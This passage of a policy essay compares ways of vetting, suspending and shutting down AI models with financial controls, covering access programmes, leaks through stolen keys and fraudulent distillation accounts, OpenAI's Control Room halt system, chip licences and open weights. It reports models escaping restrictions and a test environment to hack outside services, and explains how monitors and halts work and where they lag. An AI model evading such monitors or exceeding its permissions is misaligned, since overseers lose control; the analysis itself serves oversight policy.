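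OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving an order. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 organisations. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

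OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had approved it, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official cited a 2 June executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing of model releases. The order also set up a voluntary government review up to 30 days before release, Otto reported for the news site CyberScoop.

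Altman and the official could both be right. The request to OpenAI apparently had no legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to treat it as an order, because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market less than two weeks earlier.

In June, officials reviewed particular customers without publishing criteria like those brokers apply, so an organisation they left out couldn't tell what it needed to change. OpenAI didn't name the organisations that got in, and neither it nor Anthropic appears to have named one that officials rejected. Officials still have a role in Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the government, but hasn't said whether officials can veto one.

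The June order could also lead to broader checks on ordinary users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

### Whom the check protects

Checks on AI users mainly protect other people, whereas the accredited-investor test protects the investor, so the two need different criteria. Knowledge helps an investor pass because someone who understands a bond is less likely to lose money on it. A certificate in offensive hacking also proves knowledge, but that knowledge would make a dishonest applicant more dangerous. Wealth is no better as a test, since Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

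Anti-money-laundering checks are a closer precedent, partly because they continue after approval. Banks examine riskier customers more closely and then monitor their transactions. A blog post on Anthropic's security checks, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, makes this comparison, likening offensive security work to a bank's high-risk customers. But banks must report suspicions to a public authority, whereas the AI programmes mostly leave the developer to decide what to do.

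Licences for dangerous materials may be an even closer precedent. An American laboratory that wants to work with anthrax must register with the government. The laboratory decides which staff have a legitimate need to handle the bacteria, and the FBI checks those people against criminal, immigration and security records. This division of work is sensible because the laboratory understands the research but can't search the FBI's files. A similar arrangement could suit Specialized Access, which has few applicants, but it would be unreasonable to vet everyone who wants a model to check their code this way.

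None of these models determines who should qualify when defenders and attackers need the same skill. Rowan and a criminal gang may both ask for a way into the same server, and the important difference is whether the server's owner agreed. Anthropic requires companies' in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Both developers rely heavily on the user's word, including about targets the user hasn't chosen yet.

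A stricter scheme could check permission for each target. Firms that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to prove they control a site, for example by placing a code on it. A developer could require similar proof before its model attacked a live server. The check wouldn't help when someone studies a private copy of a widely used program, because they can look for flaws without touching anyone else's system.

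The rest of the evidence mostly shows that an applicant has a reputation to lose and that the police could find them after any misuse. That should deter many people, but it does little to stop a dishonest employee or someone who never applied.

### How access leaks

An unauthorised group was using Mythos Preview within weeks of its release, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location, helped by information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members carefully, but this didn't keep out people who got in through a contractor.

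People can also get access with stolen keys. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI models on its cloud, getting around the safeguards and reselling the access. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys would reduce how long a stolen key works, but a thief could still do a lot of damage in a week. Anthropic already refuses ordinary access keys for the higher levels and plans to stop accepting them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

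The largest known leak went through fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three had not publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

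Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many of the requests also looked harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which sent identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods or were active at coordinated times. It had an advantage over the cloud companies in the split training run because most of the evidence was in its own records. Even so, MiniMax's campaign was already running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

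The accused companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. Fraudsters most often used accounts for education, security research and start-ups, so a programme that gives researchers easier access can become a weak point. Anthropic has since strengthened the checks on all three account types.

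Stronger identity checks would make such a network much more expensive. Physical keys for 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000 at $30 each, which a large AI company could afford. Finding 20,000 people willing to lend their passports and faces would be harder. But passport and face checks would heavily burden every ordinary user, and a company with a few hundred willing employees could still copy a great deal.

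These numbers come from Anthropic, which was accusing competitors. They measure the volume of copying it detected, but not how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Anthropic believes the benefit was large and uses the case to argue for keeping export controls on chips.

### A head start for some defenders

The best argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable one. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing's first members, about 50 organisations, had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A temporary restriction can therefore be worthwhile by giving them time to repair flaws, even if some people get around it and everyone has the same capability a year later.

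However, the benefit depends on repairs, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the bottleneck. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the best security tools. About 200 had access to Mythos that month, at most 0.2% of that number.

A head start is also a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were launch partners, while smaller competitors had no access to the model. Selecting organisations whose failure could hurt 100 million people favours big ones. There is a good safety reason for that criterion, but it still lets a developer strengthen firms that were already dominant.

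Anthropic has since reduced the imbalance. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. In October it opened Defense Access on its newer Mythos models to individuals. But even a highly skilled researcher working alone still can't get Red Team Access, and a new firm without an accreditation or similar proof may have to wait a year. Security start-ups also can't yet sell a product that lets customers put their own questions to a model with reduced safeguards.

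Access controls also make independent evaluation harder. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran its main index on Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to the weaker model instead, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 at all because it wasn't publicly released, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic, and on testers it had chosen, for evidence of the danger that justified the restriction. Developers could reserve some places for independent evaluators and give them the right to publish their results. There are few such evaluators, so the added risk would probably be small.

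## Stopping a deployed AI service

Even a carefully approved customer can misuse a model, and a model working on its own can do something nobody asked for, so an AI service still needs a way to be stopped. With a hosted model, someone can intervene at any of five levels.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The developer, or a cloud company that sells the model | At the next request | Everyone who shares the account |
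| One function, such as image editing | The developer | Seconds if a switch exists, days if engineers must build one | Harmless users of that function |
| One model version | The developer and any cloud company that hosts it | Minutes to about a day | Every product built on that version |
| All copies | The developer together with every host | Depends on the slowest host | All the model's customers |
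| The chips | The data centre's operator, and perhaps one day a licensing authority | At once if the operator cuts the power, weeks if a licence has to run out | Anyone running other work on the same chips |

### From one account to every copy

Closing an account is quick, but it may cut off thousands of people who have never heard of the model's developer, because a software company might send all its customers' questions to the model through a single account. OpenAI lets businesses attach a coded identifier for each end user to their requests, so it can block one person without closing the whole account.

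Stopping a single function works only if the developer's systems keep it separate from other functions, and functions may be less separate than they look. In July 2025 OpenAI made a faulty change to a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some live services. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes about 20 minutes of failures in one model and 35 minutes of errors in ChatGPT's search function. An official who ordered a stop to the low-priority work could have unintentionally disrupted the same live services.

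A developer that withdraws one version of a model can often switch users to an older one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Restoring the previous version took about a day because engineers moved slowly to avoid causing new faults. A substitute lets most customers keep working, though a product tested on one version may behave differently on another.

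Stopping every copy of a model is harder when several companies host it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds, so a complete stop needs their help. In December 2024, OpenAI accidentally stopped most of its own service by installing a tool for monitoring reliability. Within four minutes, the tool overwhelmed the software that manages most of OpenAI's large computing clusters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that engineers found the cause within minutes, but the outage lasted three hours. This is some evidence that restarting a large AI service takes much longer than stopping it, although a planned shutdown should be more orderly.

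### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system built for deliberate stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. Suppose an AI agent in a training run starts probing a network that it has no permission to use. The process, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes it, has three steps:

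1. A monitoring model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions spots the problem. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The agent needs more output from the model to continue. The software that would produce it checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

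The 35-second delay comes from the last step, where the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid looking them up for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room recovers. This is a sensible default for containing a dangerous model, but a fault in Control Room could also stop a lot of legitimate research.

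Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs. Customers use a separate system, which OpenAI says already has ways to take models offline. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT.

If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, a thousand agents could still produce 3.5 million tokens between the decision to stop a job and the halt taking effect, and a program that an agent has already started on another machine might keep running afterwards. As with stablecoin freezes, the delay before the decision could easily be much longer than the delay after it. OpenAI has automated the decision for one easily recognised event. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

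### Locks in the chips

Nobody can use Control Room to stop a model on smuggled chips, or in a data centre whose owner refuses to cooperate. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the control into the chip. In one version, which the research institute RAND examined in 2024 as "offline licensing", a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a digitally signed message that permits a fixed amount of use. The chip counts down this allowance, then slows or stops until its owner loads a new licence. The owner can load it from a memory stick, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

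A licence of this kind would stop a service slowly. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips with 30-day licences whose expiry dates are evenly spread, and the authority decides to stop renewing them. It can't cancel the licences it has already issued, so about 333 chips stop each day, and a third are still running after 20 days. One-day licences would stop all the chips within a day, but then a single missed delivery could shut down a hospital's computers. The chip also has no easy way to identify which model it is running, so the lock would stop harmless work such as weather forecasting as well as a cyberattack.

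No government appears to require such licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is about a more modest measure, verifying where exported chips are. Nvidia argued that year that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. It also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese officials had just summoned it over suspected back doors in one of its chips. The security objection still has some force, since anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license every smuggled chip. Owners with plenty of time and physical access might also find a way to remove the lock, and millions of chips already in use would have no lock.

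### Approval that lasts for one request

For a hosted model, approval and suspension are nearly the same act, because the provider can decide whether to answer each new request. To suspend a user, the provider stops approving their requests. An issuer of tokenised bonds needs a separate power to freeze holders, because a holder that loses approval keeps its tokens.

An AI provider can therefore be more lenient in its initial checks. It can admit an applicant provisionally, watch how they use the model and, if necessary, cut them off at the next request. This works best when no single answer could do great harm. A drawback is that suspending a user can look like routine customer management. Freezing tokens interferes with someone's property, so issuers such as Circle wait for a legal reason, but an AI provider can often suspend a user under its terms of service.

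If the provider checks the user only at the start, an AI agent working for hours on a single instruction can continue after the user's approval is withdrawn, much as a wallet keeps its tokens. Control Room avoids this by checking again when the agent needs more output. Because of its 35-second delay, an old approval can remain in effect for that long after the decision to withdraw it.

### Who can order a stop

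The European Union has the broadest power specific to AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a model off the EU market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

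The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product safety law, where withdrawing a product stops further sales and recalling it also takes back the units already sold. The two differ little for a hosted model, because customers have no copy to return. National authorities have similar powers over AI systems that present a risk, and can give the company up to 15 working days to act. That may be quick enough for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is already breaking into computers.

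California came close to requiring AI developers to have a shutdown mechanism when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers used. SB 1047 therefore combined approval and suspension, the two claims this comparison tests.

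Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills put more emphasis on transparency, partly because of the controversy.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would bring back a shutdown duty for the whole country. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says that companies would also have to be able to slow their models down, and that the Homeland Security Department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence on emergency orders.

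Three larger proposals, none of which is law, were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What the government could block | Who would test models | Position in December 2026 |
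|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models it finds dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised bill with no Republican formally on it |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model released without approval | Independent organisations | Newly introduced by a Democratic senator |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of models that fail government standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

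Most of these powers are for approving a product before release, so they would be little help if a model passed its tests and became dangerous a month later. The SAFE AI Act would address that case most directly by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. This power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The Act would also require testing before a company used a model internally, and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

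Jay Obernolte's office announced a version of the FRONTIER Act in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It would also have overridden some new state laws, whereas the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

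Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration officially has no such practice, but the informal limits on GPT-5.6 in June came close to one.

### Stops that have happened

Governments have already stopped AI services under laws written for other purposes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy. It restored access in late April after responding to the Garante's concerns.

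In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had told the regulator in reply to its questions that European law did not apply to the company. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could reportedly still use it at first, and anyone could still download the model's weights. OpenAI had cooperated because it wanted to do business in Italy. The same legal power was weaker against DeepSeek, which was less interested in doing business there.

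Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after users had it produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The governments couldn't switch off Grok's image editing themselves, so they blocked the whole service. xAI restricted image editing within days, and all three governments then restored access by the beginning of February, Indonesia on conditions. A regulator that can only block a whole service can sometimes use that power to get a single function changed, although people who used Grok for other things lost access in the meantime.

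OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more selective, but they mostly affected its staff and research. OpenAI stopped internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods after the model got around its restrictions. The company then wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran some of the tasks that had gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

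Trying to reproduce the original failure is a good test for deciding when to end a suspension, and regulators could require a similar one. In this case, though, OpenAI itself decided to stop the model, designed the test and judged the results.

That summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, OpenAI made a wider pause, stopping some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding good results, remained on hold while smaller-scale work continued. No American law required the pause. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune (July 2026) notes that the promise is voluntary.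 The EU requires frontier developers to have such a safety policy.

### What the Italian ban did to programmers

The Italian ban on ChatGPT gave economists a chance to measure what people lose when an AI service stops. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Their method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

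effect of the ban = (change in Italy) − (change in the other countries).

Suppose 20% of programmers were active on a typical day in both groups before the ban. If the figure then rose to 21% in Italy and fell to 19% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, or 10% of the starting level. The method assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did in neighbouring countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested this by pretending that the ban had happened at other times, and found no similar pattern.

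Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much code Italians produced or how good it was, though they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks. Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because in early 2023 it often gave wrong answers about code, which they struggled to recognise, or because it distracted them.

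These results replaced a much larger estimate. The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used data on about 8,000 programmers and reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure referred to software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and the share of these users making one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change even in that version, so the 50% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of the ban's overall effect on output.

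Both versions found that people tried to get around the ban. The obvious tool was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than other countries' trends predicted, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by nearly 10%. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone installed one, and many employers forbid them. But if many programmers kept using ChatGPT, the estimates understate the effect of losing it.

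A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners' productivity suffered most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture the cycles of software projects. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output.

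A similar ban today would probably cause a loss much larger than around 6%. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology. AI now does far more of the work in software, and companies have built products that fail without it. The Italian evidence is a better guide to circumvention, because a national block on a hosted service still depends on knowing where the user is.

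### A frozen bond and a missing service

The Italian programmers lost the use of a tool. Fable 5 took 19 days to return worldwide after the Commerce Department's order. If an administrator froze the pension fund's bonds for that long, the fund would still own all of them afterwards and would normally have earned interest throughout.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 2,000 claims a day, and its staff can handle only 500 by hand. During a 19-day suspension, the backlog grows by 1,500 claims a day to 28,500. If the restored system can process 2,500 claims a day, it can clear 500 old claims a day on top of the new ones, so catching up takes another 57 days. Most of the harm falls on people waiting for their money, who did nothing to cause the suspension and may not know that the insurer uses AI.

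The analogy with a freeze is weakest for stopping a deployed AI service, because many people may depend on the service. An official who followed the financial practice of freezing first and investigating later would underestimate the harm. That practice is easier to defend for a single suspicious account, since few people usually depend on one.

A provider can reduce the damage by replacing the suspended model with a weaker one, as Anthropic does when Fable 5 receives a dangerous request. The insurer might then process 1,500 claims a day instead of 500, and its backlog would grow a third as fast. Businesses can also keep a second supplier ready, but that won't help if an order covers every model of the same type.

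### Kill switches in automated trading

The European Union's rule for investment firms that use trading algorithms is a better financial precedent for stopping AI. Since 2018 it has required these firms to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order, so that they can stop one faulty program without stopping the whole business. Compliance staff must either control the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does, and monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

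Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of the eight servers that handled its orders, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new software reused an old command, which on the eighth server started a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when a customer's request had been filled.

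Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody treated them as warnings. When engineers saw the flood of orders, they didn't know the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the old program run there too. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders and lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

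Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, a halt 35 seconds after the opening would have limited them to roughly $6 million. But a kill switch would have helped only if someone had been ready to use it before understanding the fault. Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it was running and made it worse. When losses mount that fast, a firm should stop broadly first and restore the healthy parts later. The opposite approach is right for slow, predictable losses like the insurer's. AI companies will probably face both situations, so they need to decide in advance which signs justify an immediate halt.

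Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse trades that have already happened. Knight Capital still had billions of dollars of shares it had never meant to buy. An AI agent's emails, payments and changes to other people's computers would also remain after the agent was shut down.

The trading rule transfers to AI better than a token freeze does because it deals with software that acts quickly and can go wrong without anyone intending harm. It also requires firms to prepare for a stop before they need one. A version for AI could require developers to record which agent took each action and for whom, name the people who can halt an agent, and practise halting one.

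The main difference is in incentives. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop once it understood the problem. An AI developer that suspends a popular model loses revenue immediately, while most of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. The EU's trading rules don't rely entirely on the firm to stop itself. Trading venues must have their own kill function, which they can use to cancel a firm's orders after the venue or a regulator has suspended that firm. Cloud companies could do the same for AI, at least when they aren't also the developer.

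## Why published model weights cannot be frozen

A trading venue can cancel a firm's orders because they are stored on the venue's machines, and a cloud company can stop a hosted model for the same reason. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where neither the developer nor a cloud company can refuse a request.

### An entry and a copy

An administrator freezes the pension fund's bonds by changing one entry in a shared table. Even if the fund has backups of its secret key and the entire ledger, it can't use them to unfreeze the bonds, because the issuer and every buyer go by the current table and wouldn't accept an edited copy.

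Recalling published weights is harder than freezing a token because the recall has to succeed for every copy, while the freeze has to succeed in only one place. A weights file contains everything the model learned, so a copy on suitable hardware answers questions as well as the original, without anyone else's agreement. If 1,000 people download a model and the developer then withdraws it and asks them all to delete it, a single person who keeps a copy can still use it and make more. If each person independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all 1,000 comply is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

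An allowlist for the weights file also stops working after the first transfer, because approved recipients can pass copies to anyone. An ERC-3643 token contract, by contrast, blocks transfers to unapproved recipients. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop them spreading.

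### Following DeepSeek's model after release

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The licence let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Italy issued an order against the company ten days later. To remove R1 altogether, an authority would have had to act at five points.

| Point in the chain | What an order could stop | What would continue |
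|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app and website | New installations, and use from blocked networks | Use through a VPN, and every copy outside DeepSeek's control |
| The official upload | New downloads from that page | Copies people already have, and uploads on other sites |
| Other companies' hosted copies | Service from each company that complies | Service from companies elsewhere |
| Modified versions | Each version that someone finds and reports | Versions under unfamiliar names |
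| Private copies | Use on a machine that investigators find | Use on all the others |

About a week after the release, Hugging Face's chief executive counted more than 500 modified versions of R1, which people had downloaded 2.5 million times, roughly five times as often as the official files. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud the day before the Italian order. In February the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, which it made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. A regulator would therefore also have had to decide what counted as R1.

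The Italian regulator was worried about personal data reaching DeepSeek, so private copies of the model were hardly a problem for it. A copy running in a Milan office sends DeepSeek nothing. Private copies are a problem for an authority worried about what users can do with the model, because it can't watch or stop those copies.

A regulator trying to freeze a model might not know where the copies are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committee's joint investigation with another House committee looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owned the coding tool Cursor. All three are large companies that, unlike a criminal group, would probably obey an order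 to remove a model.

Governments have had more success with computers they control. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a defence law required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful.

### Smart contracts that nobody can change

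The US Treasury faced a similar limit when it sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash in 2022. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's money. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new wallet by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts that hold the pools, so no administrator could freeze a deposit or close a pool.

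The Treasury's sanctions covered Tornado Cash, its website and a list of wallet addresses, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). Six users sued, but the district court sided with the Treasury. According to the law firm BCLP, the court held that the contracts were property and that the organisation behind the service had an interest in them because they earned it revenue.

On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that property has to be something a person can own. The court reasoned that nobody could change or remove these contracts, so nobody, not even their creators, owned or controlled them (600 Camp, *What is “property”?*, 2024). Greenberg Traurig (2024) identifies another ground for the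 decision, which is that nobody could exclude other people from using the contracts.

The ruling was narrower than some of its supporters suggested. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, describes it as a conclusion about unchangeable contracts under particular sanctions legislation. The government can still act against contracts that somebody is able to alter. Congress could also amend the statute's definition of property, but nobody would be able to switch off the unchangeable contracts even then.

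The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. The next month the district court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. People connected with the service could still be punished. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. A Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. Americans who knowingly deal with a sanctioned person still break the law, whatever software they use.

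Open weights are in much the same legal position. A government can punish someone for uploading a dangerous model or for using it to attack a hospital, but the punishment doesn't disable the file. Punishment can still deter people. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply after the sanctions, although the contracts worked as before.

Even an unchangeable contract is easier to obstruct than a weights file, because using the contract requires other people's computers, whereas a person can run a downloaded model without anyone else processing the request. For a time in late 2022, more than 70% of new Ethereum blocks came through systems that left out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. If 75% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits on average 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 blocks, or about 48 seconds. This delay is minor, but the transaction would never go through if every block producer refused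 it.

Some tokenised securities can also be transferred without anyone's approval. Hong Kong's SFC treats a token as bearer form if whoever controls it can exercise the holder's rights, such as claiming repayment of a bond. When such a token can move freely on a permissionless network, its holders may have no recourse after a theft, and anonymous transfers make money laundering easier than with registered securities. The SFC does not ban these tokens, but it sets out extra considerations for the firms that handle and store them.

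Yet the holder of a bearer bond still depends on the issuer to pay, and a court can order the issuer not to. Britain used this kind of dependence when it abolished bearer shares in 2015. Holders had nine months to exchange them for registered shares, and companies had to cancel the rest. A government could similarly stop developers from publishing new weights, but it couldn't cancel the copies that people failed to hand in.

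### How far open-weight models trail

How much this matters depends on how capable the published models are. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI and Mistral Large 4 from France's Mistral, and with three leading hosted models, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon ran most of the tests itself. Higher scores are better.

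| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best of the three hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, computer use by typed commands) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |

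The gap between open-weight and hosted models varies widely between tests. An open-weight model leads on DeepSWE, while on Amazon's very long tasks the best hosted model scores more than three times as high as Ergo. Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. But Ergo does better against its open-weight rivals on Amazon's own tests than on most public ones, so Amazon's results need some caution too. Mistral reports 41% for its model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far above the 30.1% that Amazon measured.

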